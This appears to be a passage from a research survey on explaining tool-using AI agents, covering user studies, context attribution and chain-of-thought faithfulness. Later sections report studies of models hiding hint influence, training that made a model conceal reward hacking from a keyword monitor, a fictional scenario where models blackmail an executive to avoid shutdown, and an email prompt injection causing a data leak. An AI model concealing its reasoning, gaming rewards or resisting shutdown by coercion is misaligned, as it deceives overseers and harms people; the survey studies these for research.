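Conversely, people can learn more from an explanation but hardly rate it higher. In *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2022) asked 116 people about teams of simulated search-and-rescue robots, such as which robots had to work together to remove an obstacle. Participants saw the team's most likely plan as a chart in one part of the study and as an animation in another. In a separate task, they read answers to questions about the robots, either with irrelevant details filtered out and necessary cooperation included, or without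 these changes.

In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026) studied robots that each act on their own limited view. In a study with 20 participants, they compared a joint summary of which robots do which tasks, and in what order, with a separate flowchart for each robot. Another 21 people compared two kinds of answers to questions about the robots, one of them new. These participants predicted the robots' behaviour better with the new answers and rated those answers higher on all seven qualities.

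| Comparison | Correct answers | Ratings of the first option |
|---|---|---|
| Causal explanations or video alone (Madumal and colleagues) | 5.5 or 4.2 out of 8 | Higher for sufficient detail, but not for understanding |
| Chart or animation (Boggess and colleagues, 2022) | 1.8 or 0.9 out of 2 | Higher for completeness only |
| Filtered or unfiltered answers (Boggess and colleagues, 2022) | 5.2 or 2.3 out of 6 | Higher on all seven qualities |
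| Joint summary or separate flowcharts (Boggess and colleagues, 2026) | 4.25 or 3.1 out of 6 | Higher for completeness only |
| Written summary or highlights video (Admoni and colleagues) | No significant difference | Higher on all eight qualities |

People who saw the animations answered half as many questions correctly but felt they understood the robots about as well. Boggess and colleagues suggest that people like to watch things move. In the 2026 comparison of summaries, participants learned their scores before they gave their ratings, but still rated the joint summary higher on only one quality. The flowcharts' familiar look may have offset their poor results in the ratings.

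Ratings and understanding can differ because readers seldom know what an explanation leaves out or gets wrong. One participant in the SySLLM study said that the agent in the video seemed to turn at random and that "The summary explains why." That is a good reason to prefer the summary if its explanation is true, but the participant could not check, and a false explanation could have been just as satisfying.

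Correct answers are also limited evidence. In the robot studies, the better explanation directly stated the answers to some questions, such as whether one task must always come before another, while people given the other explanation had to piece them together. Correct answers to these questions show that people can find and use the information, which is useful, but not that they could predict how the robots would behave in a situation the explanation doesn't cover.

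### Trust in a bad agent

More trust is an improvement only if the agent deserves it. Madumal and colleagues found that their explanations did not significantly affect trust, and suggested that their agent might not be a trustworthy player. If so, an explanation that increased trust would have misled people.

In *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018) measured trust by asking people whether they would take control from an agent. Their 60 participants judged two policies for driving a simulated car. Both crashed about equally often, but the worse one failed in a few simple situations that the better one could handle. One group saw ten critical states for each policy. A state is critical when the policy's value estimates imply that a random action would be much worse than the best one. The other participants saw either a one-minute drive or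 randomly chosen moments.

Only the group that saw critical states was significantly more willing to take control from the worse policy than from the better one. But this group was also less willing than the others to take control from either policy. Seeing critical states helped people tell the policies apart but also made them trust the worse one more. Some of that extra trust may have been justified, since even the worse policy drove well in many situations. Huang and colleagues' main test combined the answers for seven critical situations, so it doesn't show whether people left the car in control in the situations where it would fail.

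An earlier experiment with 72 people shows how an explanation can hide an agent's fault by leaving out a situation. Huang and colleagues put together sets of critical states for a Pong agent by hand. Participants who saw the agent make a wrong move trusted it much less than those who saw a correct set. Others saw a set with one important situation missing, which implied that the agent didn't know when it had to move up quickly to reach the ball. Their trust ratings were not significantly lower than those of participants who saw the correct set. HIGHLIGHTS videos can also leave out important situations, because they rely on the agent's own value estimates.

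### What a test of a long run would need

Explanations of a classifier are easier to test than explanations of a sequential agent. A participant sees an input, such as a loan application, with or without an explanation of similar decisions, and predicts the output. The researcher then compares the prediction with the classifier's actual output. Each application is a separate trial, so one person can make predictions for many unrelated cases in a few minutes.

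The StarCraft study kept its trials short by using 10-second clips and asking only about the next action. Anderson and colleagues allowed 12 minutes for the first decision and 8 for each of the others, so 14 decisions filled a two-hour session. At 8 minutes per step, a run of 200 steps would take nearly 27 hours. The 200 answers would also be much weaker evidence than answers about 200 separate runs, because each step depends on the ones before it. A high score could mean very little. If 190 steps are routine and a participant gets only those right, the score is 95%, even if the other ten steps decided the result.

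A better test would stop the run at a few points and ask participants how likely the agent is to fail. Because runs vary, the researchers would need to restart the agent several times from each point to estimate how often it fails. Suppose a participant puts the chance of failure at 20% and the agent fails in nine of ten restarts. The squared error is $(0.2 - 0.9)^2 = 0.49$, where 0 would be a perfect forecast. Asking participants to find the faulty step would not always work, since many failed runs have no single step where they went wrong.

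The test would also have to include good and bad runs that look alike. In the cancelled-ticket example, a reviewer could read the log up to step 8 and decide whether to let the agent cancel. Other reviewers would get a matching run in which the ticket really was refundable. Suppose the results were as follows:

| What the reviewers saw | Stopped the wrong cancellation | Stopped the correct cancellation |
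|---|---|---|
| Log only | 40% | 30% |
| Log and explanation | 30% | 5% |

The explanation made reviewers better at telling the two runs apart, widening the gap from 10 to 25 percentage points. But it also raised the share of wrong cancellations that go through from 60% to 70%. A single trust rating would not show these two effects. Whether the explanation is worth using depends on how common wrong cancellations are and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

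Finally, the test would need a group that reads an equally fluent explanation taken from a different run. If these reviewers become just as confident as those who read the real explanation, and let just as many cancellations through, the real explanation worked by persuasion and its content made no difference. All groups should also have the same total time, so that time spent on an explanation leaves less for the log.

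## Which of these methods still work for tool-using language model agents?

The user studies tested explanations of agents that play games, drive simulated cars or move through small virtual worlds. Methods for such agents are usually designed for agents that observe a fixed set of features and pick from a short list of actions. They also tend to rely on a known reward or value function, a simulator that researchers can reset, and the ability to easily run thousands of episodes. A language model that uses tools meets few of these conditions in full.

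### Where the assumptions fail

On a four-by-four Minesweeper board, the agent sees the same 16 squares at every step. A language model's context gains a message or tool result at every step, and earlier ones may be removed. The software for *The Tool Decathlon* (2025), a benchmark of long tasks, cuts off any tool result longer than 100,000 characters. If the context still becomes too long, it clears everything except the user's first message and previews of the last ten turns. Other systems, such as the one in *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026), use compaction, which replaces older messages with a summary when the context is nearly full. *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026) quotes DeepSeek's account of a model that keeps its reasoning while it reads tool results but discards it when the user sends a new message.

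When an agent summarizes earlier messages to shorten its context, a message that mattered at step 9 may be missing from the input at step 90. An attribution for step 90 can score the summary that replaced it. Finding the original message requires another attribution, for the step that wrote the summary.

Tool-using agents also lack a short list of possible actions. The StarCraft agent had four, but a tool call is text containing a tool's name and its arguments, so the number of possible calls is practically unlimited. HIGHLIGHTS compares the best and worst actions in a state to judge how important the state is. For an agent that can edit a database, the worst action is nearly always to destroy something important, so nearly every step would look critical, even routine ones. The probability of the call the agent made is still well defined, although many commercial providers don't reveal it.

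A company that deploys an agent usually can't read value estimates from it, and the reward may exist only on a benchmark. For example, τ-bench compares the final database with a correct one, but a real airline has no correct database to compare against.

Resetting the environment is often impossible. Liu and Li point out that hidden state, irreversible actions and changes in outside services limit how well anyone can rerun a task from the middle. They add that a text log alone doesn't contain the snapshots and random seeds this requires. Runs also cost money. Chaduvula and colleagues report costs of $11.36 for 50 airline tasks and $14.15 for 33 web tasks, or about 23 and 43 cents per task. At 23 cents per episode, a million practice episodes would cost about $230,000.

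### What carries over

| Method family | What it needs | How the cost grows with the length of a run | Nearest equivalent for tool-using agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Separable pieces of input and the probability of the action | With the square of the number of steps, if every action gets one test per earlier message | Context attribution |
| Reward decomposition | A reward with known parts, and an estimate for each | In proportion to the number of steps, once the estimates exist | No close equivalent |
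| Causal graphs | A list of variables and what affects what | In proportion to the number of steps | Graphs of which tool results later calls reuse |
| Counterfactuals over a run | An environment that can restart from any step | With the square, if every step gets a rerun | Replay from a chosen step |
| Critical steps | Value estimates or many episodes | In proportion with a trained scorer, with the square if it relies on reruns | Process reward models |
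| Surrogate policies | Fixed features, few actions and a way to query the agent | In proportion to the number of recorded steps | Written summaries of behaviour |
| Training-data attribution | The training data and the model's weights | In proportion to the number of actions, with a search of the training data for each | Influence functions, with poor results |

Rerunning a task from each of its steps soon becomes impractical, because the total number of steps to run grows with the square of the task's length. For a 200-step task, one rerun from each step takes 20,100 steps, about as many as 100 complete runs. Ten reruns from each step would take about as many steps as 1,000 complete runs and would give only a rough estimate of how often the agent fails.

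Process reward models, which score each step of a run much as a value function would, avoid most of this computation. Liu and Li describe two ways to get such scores. IPR tries alternative actions at intermediate points and completes the run many times to see what follows. AgentPRM trains a model to predict how each decision relates to the long-term return, and that model then needs no reruns. Both kinds of score indicate which steps tend to precede success. In the cancelled-ticket example, a trained scorer would mark down step 3 only if it had learned to check a note against the fare rule.

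Some older methods for finding critical steps need only logs with known outcomes. According to Cheng and colleagues, AIRS trains a neural network on recorded runs to estimate how much each state contributed to the final reward. Companies that run agents have plenty of logs, so this requirement is easy to meet. But the estimates are only as good as the recordings, and they are unreliable for situations the recordings don't cover.

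Reward decomposition transfers badly to tool-using language model agents. A reward of 1 or 0 at the end of a run has few parts to separate. Even τ-bench, which checks both the database and the agent's messages, combines the two checks into one result. The language model also doesn't choose a tool call by adding up estimates of each part of the reward. Someone could train a separate model to forecast each part, but its forecasts wouldn't be the agent's own expectations.

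Causal graphs now take less work to build. Madumal and colleagues needed a person to draw the graph, whereas *ContextRender* (2026) builds one from the log by recording which tool results the agent reuses in later calls. In one task, an agent looked up a contact list at turn 8 and needed Nancy's email address from it at turn 18 to pay her for dinner. Selecting earlier results by recency or by similarity to the current step left out the contact list. The software uses such links to decide what to keep in the context, but a reviewer can also use them to see where the address came from.

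Such a link shows that the agent reused information, but not that it would have acted differently without it. It also works best when a later call copies an exact value. Liu and Li describe another system, NeuroTaint, that follows untrusted text even after the agent has reworded it or stored it in memory. The cancelled ticket would be harder to explain this way, because the agent's mistake was ignoring the fare rule. A graph of reused information would have no link from the rule to the cancellation, and a reviewer would have to notice that it was missing.

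Surrogate policies are hard to use for tool-using language model agents because a small decision tree needs a fixed list of features to test, and another language model trained to imitate the agent would be no easier to read than the agent itself. Written summaries such as SySLLM's are the closest alternative, but Admoni and colleagues tested them on agents in small virtual worlds, whose runs were much simpler than a software repair.

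Training-data attribution has the weakest record. Influence functions estimate how a model would change if one training example counted for more or less. Cheng and colleagues' February 2025 survey cites studies in which influence functions performed poorly on language models, and gives three possible reasons: the necessary approximations become inaccurate at that scale, fine-tuning may stop before the model has converged, and a change in the weights need not produce a matching change in behaviour. Deshmukh and colleagues retrained an agent without one group of runs at a time. Applying their approach here would mean retraining a large language model for every group.

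### A comparison of a classifier and two agents

Feature attribution has the most new work of any family of methods, but Chaduvula and colleagues (February 2026) questioned its use for agents. They studied the job-advertisement classifiers, with stability scores of 0.86 and 0.61, and the 50 airline tasks. They also studied a GPT-4.1 agent on 33 tasks from AssistantBench, which requires an agent to navigate websites and gather information.

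GPT-5 marked the same six faults in both sets of runs, without access to the outcomes. The table converts the paper's airline rates into counts and adds each fault's average SHAP score in the logistic regression that predicted success from the marks:

| Fault | Failed runs with it (of 19) | Successful runs with it (of 31) | Average size of SHAP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straying from the user's intent | 12 | 13 | 0.473 |
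| Losing track of the task's state | 10 | 6 | 0.422 |
| Using a tool incorrectly | 6 | 14 | 0.415 |
| Choosing the wrong tool | 5 | 9 | 0.122 |
| Failing to notice or recover from errors | 13 | 21 | 0.115 |
| Departing from the plan | 4 | 4 | 0.090 |

Losing track of the task's state was 2.7 times as common in failed runs as in successful ones. Runs with this fault succeeded 38% of the time, compared with 74% for the others. Incorrect tool use got almost as high a SHAP score, but runs with that fault succeeded more often (70% against 57%). The scores in the table don't show this because they ignore direction. Chaduvula and colleagues suggest that the mark often captured minor errors by agents attempting more complex tool use. With only 20 such runs, the difference could also be due to chance.

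The SHAP scores explain the logistic regression rather than the agent, so they don't test Chaduvula and colleagues' claim that attribution can't reliably diagnose an agent's run. Each mark describes a whole run, so no method that uses only the marks could identify a particular step. The researchers also didn't measure the stability of attributions for an agent, so there is no agent figure to compare with the classifier's 0.86.

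The researchers also report no check of their other claim, that a judge can diagnose failures by reading the log. GPT-5 judged each run only once, and the paper reports no comparison with human labels to show whether its judgments were correct or pointed to the right part of the log. The researchers acknowledge that the judge is subjective and that their conclusions are mainly correlational. For example, a difficult task could make an agent both lose track of the state and fail.

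The numbers are also small, and the rates imply 19 failures while the paper's table of results lists 22. If three of the apparent successes were really failures, the ratio of 2.7 could be anywhere from 2.1 to 5.5, depending on which runs they were. Without any correction, the counts for state tracking give a p-value of about 0.03 on Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small tables. That would be suggestive for a single comparison, but it is weak evidence here because this is one of six comparisons.

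Only two of the 33 web tasks succeeded. Chaduvula and colleagues call choosing the wrong tool a decisive fault in these tasks because it appeared in 15 of the 31 failed runs and in neither successful one. But even if the fault were unrelated to the outcome, there would be a 29% chance that neither successful run contained it. They also report 17.39% accuracy on these tasks, although two successes in 33 is 6%. Partial credit might explain the difference.

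The experiment supports the more modest claim that a model reading logs can mark faults consistently enough for one of the marks to separate failed airline runs from successful ones to some degree. Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Transparency in Agentic AI*, also argue that existing explanation methods are largely limited to isolated steps. Their paper is a literature survey without new experiments, and four of its five authors also worked on the experiment above.

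Chaduvula and colleagues accept that scores for a single step can be informative if they come with the agent's state and available actions. They didn't test this, but other researchers have.

### Which earlier message led to this tool call?

Context attribution scores the parts of a language model's input by their effect on its output. For an agent, the parts can be earlier messages, notes and tool results, $c_1, \dots, c_n$, and the output is the agent's next tool call, $a$. The scores usually depend on the log probability that a model gives that exact call.

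Leave-one-out removes a single item from the full context:

$$\text{drop}_i = \log p(a \mid c_1, \dots, c_n) - \log p(a \mid \text{all items except } c_i).$$

Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, instead reveal the context one item at a time and record how much each new item raises the probability:

$$\text{gain}_i = \log p(a \mid c_1, \dots, c_i) - \log p(a \mid c_1, \dots, c_{i-1}).$$

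The two scores can blame different items. Take a version of the cancelled ticket in which the agent's promise to the customer repeats the error in its note, so that either one is usually enough to make it cancel. Suppose the probability of the cancellation is 2% after the customer's request and then changes as follows:

| Next item in the context | Probability after reading this far | Gain | Probability if only this item is missing | Drop |
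|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fare rule | 1% | −0.69 | 97% | −0.02 |
| Wrong note | 10% | 2.30 | 90% | 0.05 |
| Promise of a refund | 20% | 0.69 | 90% | 0.05 |
| Customer's confirmation | 95% | 1.56 | 20% | 1.56 |

The gain is largest for the note. Leave-one-out gives the note almost no credit, because the agent can still learn from the promise that the fare is refundable. The but-for test has the same weakness with backup causes. Removing the note and the promise together would lower the probability to, say, 3%, a drop of 3.46. The gain also has a weakness because it depends on the order of the items. If the same error appeared twice, the first appearance would usually get most of the credit.

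After finding the most influential messages, Qian and colleagues look for the sentences responsible. For a sentence $s$ in a context $C$, they add the drop from removing it to a "hold" score, which compares the probability given the sentence alone with the probability given the full context. The full-context term cancels, which leaves

$$\log p(a \mid s) - \log p(a \mid C \text{ without } s).$$

A sentence therefore scores highly if the action is more likely given that sentence alone than given everything else.

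In one example, a financial assistant instructed to be extremely frugal recommended a $1,000 chair. The highest-scoring message was the user's report about an expensive laptop, bought against the assistant's advice. The highest-scoring sentence in that message was the user's statement that the laptop's performance had helped them earn $800. In another example, the method traced a leak of private data to an email containing instructions to ignore all previous instructions.

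Qian and colleagues built eight such runs with Llama-3.1-70B and computed the scores with the same model, so the scores use the acting model's own probabilities. Five people marked the sentences they thought were responsible. In 94% of cases, the method's top sentence was one that all five had marked, compared with 81% for leave-one-out. These figures are consistent with 15 and 13 out of 16, which would be a difference of only two cases. The runs were also built to have a clear cause, which many real runs don't have.

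### Longer runs and more distant causes

A larger test gave much lower figures. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, collected 1,351 runs in which an agent did what the user wanted, did something unsafe or refused. Each run has a label for the item most responsible for the final behaviour. The table shows how often each method ranked that item first:

| Behaviour | Gain | Leave-one-out | Leave-one-out, cause immediately before | Leave-one-out, cause further back |
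|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did what the user wanted | 62% | 37% | 100% | 12% |
| Did something unsafe | 34% | 54% | 85% | 37% |
| Refused | 15% | 70% | 95% | 45% |
| All | 37% | 54% | 92% | 30% |

Leave-one-out did better overall only because it was good at finding causes immediately before the action. When the cause was further back, it succeeded 30% of the time, compared with 32% for the gain method. The 100% is also less impressive than it looks, because in those runs the only candidates were the system's instructions and the user's request.

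Language models helped produce the labels, and Chen and colleagues accept that some runs have other plausible explanations. The benchmark also allows only one main cause per run, so a method is marked wrong if it picks the other half of a joint cause. Even so, the effect of distance suggests that the methods may do worse on long tasks. Average run length ranged from 7 to 22 items across the parts of the benchmark, and the longest run had 97, whereas a tool-using agent may take hundreds of steps.

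Part of the difficulty may be that a single action has several bases. In an example from Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution*, an agent cancels a flight reservation. The airline's policy and the customer's confirmation explain why it cancelled, while the customer's first message explains how it knew the reservation number. Their method therefore takes a question as well as an action:

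1. It writes an alternative to the action that leaves out the part in question, such as continuing without committing to that reservation number.
2. A small open model reads the history and compares the real action with the alternative.
3. One backward pass through the model measures how sensitive this comparison is to each word in the history.
4. The method gives more weight to words related to the question, then combines the word scores into a ranking of messages.

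Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues built a benchmark of 1,396 questions about recorded runs and used 1,041 of them for the main test. The method's accuracy varied across three small models. With one, it ranked the correct source first in 38% of cases, behind leave-one-out at 45%. With the other two, it reached 57% and 54%, while methods that remove parts of the input reached 32–38%. Combining all three models, with another language model to settle disagreements, raised accuracy to 64.5%. Among the commercial models that were simply given the whole log, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, at 60.4%. These were not the strongest models available, since the researchers used the newer GPT-5.6 for their annotations.

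The removal methods were at a disadvantage because they didn't receive the question. In a further test, the researchers kept the run and the action the same but swapped in a question with a different answer. The average reciprocal rank of the original source fell from 0.67 to 0.36, where 1 would mean it always ranked first.

Finding a source is also easier than reconstructing how it led to the action. The combined system recovered the exact set of intermediate steps for only 30% of questions, about the same share as Claude Sonnet 4.6.

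### The price of a score

Computing exact Shapley values is infeasible for most runs. The histories in Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues' test had about 40 items, which have over a trillion subsets. ContextCite, a 2024 method by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, instead removes random groups of items and fits a simple formula that predicts the effect. In the same test, it used 64 model calls per action, compared with about 41 for leave-one-out and three passes (two forward and one backward) for the new method.

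For a run of 200 actions in which each step adds one item, leave-one-out needs 19,900 removals to explain every action. A method that uses three passes per action needs 600 passes in total. Each pass still has to read a growing history, so even with this method the amount of text processed grows with the square of the run's length. Gradient methods also use a lot of memory, and Qian and colleagues ran out when they tried one on their longer cases.

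Other researchers reduce the number of tests. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) uses a search to find the influential texts in a long context. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) assigns each piece of the context a number $w_i$ from 0 (fully present) to 1 (removed). A backward pass shows the effect of changing each $w_i$ slightly. To estimate the additional effects of raising a $w_i$ all the way to 1, the method measures the model's response to random combinations of all the $w_i$. It then fully removes only the pieces whose estimates seem least certain.

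Liaw and colleagues proved that this works if small changes to the dials have well-behaved effects, a condition they call stability. For an error of about $\varepsilon$, the number of model calls is then proportional to

$$\frac{\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}}{\varepsilon}$$

and doesn't depend on the number of pieces. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ the expression is about 215, to be multiplied by an unknown constant. Leave-one-out may therefore remain cheaper for 40 messages, while the new method should help with thousands of separate words. Liaw and colleagues tested it on a small retrieval task with Llama-3.2-1B, which is far smaller than the models behind most tool-using agents. It also needs access to the model's internals.

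### What a high or low score means

A low score can mean that a message was irrelevant, or that the model had already learned what it contained. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) gives the example of a passage about pandas, a data-analysis library. The passage supports the model's answer but gets a low score because the model learned the same fact in training. An airline agent that has already learned a common baggage rule could likewise follow it without depending on the copy in its instructions.

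To test this, Trinh and colleagues trained models on some of the information that later appeared in the context, then compared each method's ranking of the passages before and after training. For Llama 3 8B, the agreement between the two rankings ranged from 0.36 to 0.43 across four methods, where 1 means identical rankings. Trinh and colleagues call such scores unfaithful, but whether they are depends on the question being asked. If removing a passage changes nothing, the passage did have little effect on the answer. However, an auditor who wants to know whether an action had a basis in policy would be wrong to conclude from a low score that it had none.

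Attribution based on the model's internals can produce the opposite error. *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025) uses an attention head, a component that carries information from one part of the text to another, to find the passage behind an answer. The head gave the relevant passage a high score even when the model had answered from memory. The method was designed for answers copied from a text, which is more like copying a reservation number into a tool call than deciding to cancel the reservation.

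Scores for an agent's stored memories have a further problem when they are based on the rewards of past runs. *Top-$k$ Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined* (2026) proves that if an agent always retrieves the same number of memories, the rewards can't determine how much credit each one deserves. For example, suppose the expected reward is a baseline plus the values of the five memories retrieved. Raising every memory's value by 1 and lowering the baseline by 5 would predict the same rewards, so the data can't show whether a memory helps or harms compared with retrieving nothing.

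Many companies can't inspect the model they use, so Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues compute their scores with separate small models. Some of these found the labelled sources better than the acting model did, even though they agreed less with its choices of action. This is useful for auditors, but it suggests that the scores capture which messages look like the basis for an action rather than which ones the agent relied on. The researchers describe the result as a trace through the visible history, distinct from what caused the action inside the model.

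For the cancelled ticket, an auditor could start at step 9 and follow such traces backwards from the cancellation to the promise, then to the note, and then to the fare rule. Each link adds another chance of error. If each link were right 64.5% of the time, independently of the others, all three would be right in about 27% of cases. Even a perfect trace would only lead back to the point where the agent read "non-refundable" and wrote "refundable", and no score for the messages in its context can explain why it did that.

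## Can the agent's written reasoning or internal activations explain its course?

The log of the cancelled ticket may explain the slip at step 3, because many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. It might show that the agent confused two fares or misapplied an exception for illness. Game-playing agents leave no such record. A chain of thought is useful only if it is faithful, and a model can write a sensible reason for an action that had a different cause. Researchers therefore also study a network's activations, the numbers its layers compute as it processes an input.

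### Hints that go unmentioned

Researchers can test faithfulness by giving a model a known reason to change its answer. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the change, and faithful reasoning would mention it. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two models with six kinds of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had influenced it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than faithful reasoning.

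In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 models with downloadable weights on 498 questions, using the same six kinds of hint. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, about 29% of the runs that included one. The share of these cases where the reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted this share better than its size did. The share also varied by kind of hint, and was 53.9% for hints that invited the model to agree with someone else's answer.

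These percentages depend on how the cases are classified. Three methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points, so small differences between models mean little. Some answers may also have changed simply because any rewording of a question can change an answer, in which case the reasoning omitted nothing relevant.

A keyword search found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that models recognize a hint's influence and then suppress the acknowledgment. A simpler possibility is that final answers are short and omit most of the reasoning. Either way, a log that keeps an agent's messages but discards its reasoning would lose most of the acknowledgments.

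Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for it on standard benchmarks. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and argues for it differently each time. For example, a model might say yes both when asked whether one river is longer than another and when asked the reverse. Models trained to reason at length were generally more faithful, but not entirely so.

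All these tests used questions that a model answers in a single response. For a tool-using agent, the counterpart of a hint might be an email it reads at step 4 that affects its choice at step 40. A researcher could run the agent with and without the email, but the two runs would soon differ in many other ways, so the email would be the only difference between them just until the first action after it.

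### Training pressure on the reasoning

Training can also teach a model to leave things out of its written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a training run in which the model's written reasoning could directly affect its reward. Google studied how this affected reward hacking, which means earning a reward through a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model, so its results don't describe Argon itself.

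*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a report in which terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in a model's reasoning over the course of training, while solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

A rough calculation shows how misleading the reasoning had become. If the number of shortcuts rose by 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned shortcuts would have risen from about 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones fell only from 89 to 80. Most of the 61% drop would then come from the model using fewer such words when it discussed a shortcut. A monitor that counted those words would have shown a large improvement even though the model was taking more shortcuts.

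Google also examined a comparable run in which the reasoning was hidden from the process that set the rewards. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which suggests that the direct pressure was the cause. But removing such pressure may not be enough. In Anthropic's 2025 tests, models that learned through reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

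### Replacing one sentence

A consideration mentioned in the reasoning may have had no effect on the result. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, measured the effect of each sentence by having the model continue from that point many times. For sentence $S_i$, they generated 100 continuations that kept the sentence and 100 that kept only the text before it, so the model wrote a new sentence $T_i$ in its place. They discarded continuations in which $T_i$ meant much the same as $S_i$, because these don't show what happens without $S_i$.

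Let $p(A)$ be the distribution of final answers with the original sentence and $p(A')$ the distribution with a different one. The sentence's importance is the divergence between them:

$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{KL}\bigl[p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\,\|\,p(A)\bigr], \qquad D_{KL}[p'\,\|\,p] = \sum_a p'(a)\log\frac{p'(a)}{p(a)}.$$

Suppose the model answers "19" in 80% of continuations and "20" in 20% when it keeps the sentence, but "19" in 30% and "20" in 70% when it writes something else. The sentence's importance is then $0.3\log(0.3/0.8) + 0.7\log(0.7/0.2) = 0.58$. It would be 0 if the percentages had stayed the same.

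In one of the paper's examples, a model was asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first counted four binary digits for each of the five digits, which gave 20. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 is 0110 in binary and the leading zero doesn't count. In sentence 13, the model set out to convert the number to decimal and then to binary, and its chance of reaching the correct answer rose sharply. An older method, in which the model is interrupted after each sentence and must answer immediately, did not reveal the importance of this sentence because the model had not yet done the conversion.

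The two methods also gave different results about which kinds of sentences matter most. Calculations had the largest effect when the model had to answer at once. Sentences that stated a plan or expressed doubt about an earlier step mattered most when the model could continue. A likely reason is that a plan largely determines the calculations that follow, so the model will often redo a calculation that has been removed.

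Bogdan and colleagues compared these scores with a faster measure, which stops the model from attending to a sentence and records how its predictions for later sentences change. The two measures agreed only weakly, with an average rank correlation of 0.20 across 20 responses. Some disagreement is expected because the faster method measures only direct effects, while resampling also includes indirect ones.

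The 20 responses came from ten mathematics problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. Such problems suit the method because the model's answer varies between attempts. If a model makes the same mistake every time, new continuations will repeat it and every sentence will look unimportant. Credit assignment failed to identify habitual mistakes for the same reason.

### Sentences that come back

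A model may also write a deleted idea again a few sentences later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore measured a sentence's resilience, the number of times they had to intervene before its content stopped reappearing. They then compared final outcomes using only continuations in which the content never reappeared.

Macar and colleagues applied this to a fictional scenario in which an AI assistant reads a company's emails. It learns that an executive named Kyle will shut it down that afternoon and that he is having an affair. The assistant can send emails, and some models use them to blackmail him. For each of four models, the researchers took 20 responses that ended in blackmail and generated 100 continuations per sentence.

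The reasoning often contained statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations." Removing these statements completely hardly changed what the models did, though a reader would naturally take them as the motive. Their importance, measured as a divergence, was about 0.001 to 0.003. If a model blackmailed Kyle half the time, a divergence of 0.003 would correspond to a change of about four percentage points. These statements were also the easiest to remove, disappearing after about one to four interventions. Sentences in which the models planned the blackmail were harder to remove and had larger effects.

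Macar and colleagues suggest that the statements about survival are rationalizations rather than causes. But removing a statement leaves the emails about the shutdown in place, and a model could respond to the threat without writing about it. The researchers acknowledge that their method can't rule this out, since it examines only text.

The result also depends on how the replacement sentence is produced. When the researchers inserted handwritten sentences expressing doubt or ethical concerns, the models often ignored them, and the rate of blackmail changed little. When they instead sampled sentences with similar meanings from the model at the same point, the effects were much larger, and some of the sentences eliminated blackmail. An engineer who types "Wait, is this fare really refundable?" into the airline agent's reasoning and sees no change could therefore wrongly conclude that doubt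 would have made no difference.

Resampling can also show how a hint affects reasoning that doesn't mention it. Macar and colleagues collected 40 pieces of reasoning in which a model had followed a hint without mentioning it. They moved the first few sentences of each into a prompt without the hint and let the model finish, then repeated this with more and more sentences. The model gave the hinted answer more often as it received more of the text, and the rate usually rose gradually, with no single sentence responsible. The hint had influenced many small choices, such as which facts to recall and whether to reconsider. The model wrote "Wait" 30% less often when it had seen a hint.

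In this "nudged reasoning", as Macar and colleagues call it, the steps do lead to the answer, unlike those of a made-up justification, but something outside the text has biased which steps the model takes. The same can happen when models judge job applicants. Qwen3-8B read identical résumés under names associated with different ethnicities and genders. Models' reasoning in this task almost never mentions ethnicity or gender. Yet the presence or absence of certain kinds of sentence, such as ones calling the candidate overqualified, statistically accounted for 77.5% of the difference in decisions between Black women and White men. A reviewer would find nothing wrong in any one response and could see the bias only by comparing many.

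### From a response to a run with tools

The blackmail scenario comes closest to a tool-using agent, but the model reads all the emails at once and replies once. In a longer run, a researcher can use the same method to measure how a sentence affects the next tool call. The model only has to write the call, not execute it, so the test is safe even for irreversible actions. For example, at step 9 of the cancelled ticket, the agent could write 100 possible next actions without cancelling anything.

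The effect on the final result is harder to measure, because the tools and the customer must respond to each new action. Measuring it requires rerunning whole steps of the agent in a resettable environment.

The amount of computation needed for resampling is a problem even without tools. The responses in *Thought Anchors* averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens (words or parts of words). Generating 100 continuations per sentence, each about half the length of the response on average, would take roughly 30 million tokens per response. Macar and colleagues consider resampling better suited to later analysis than to live monitoring.

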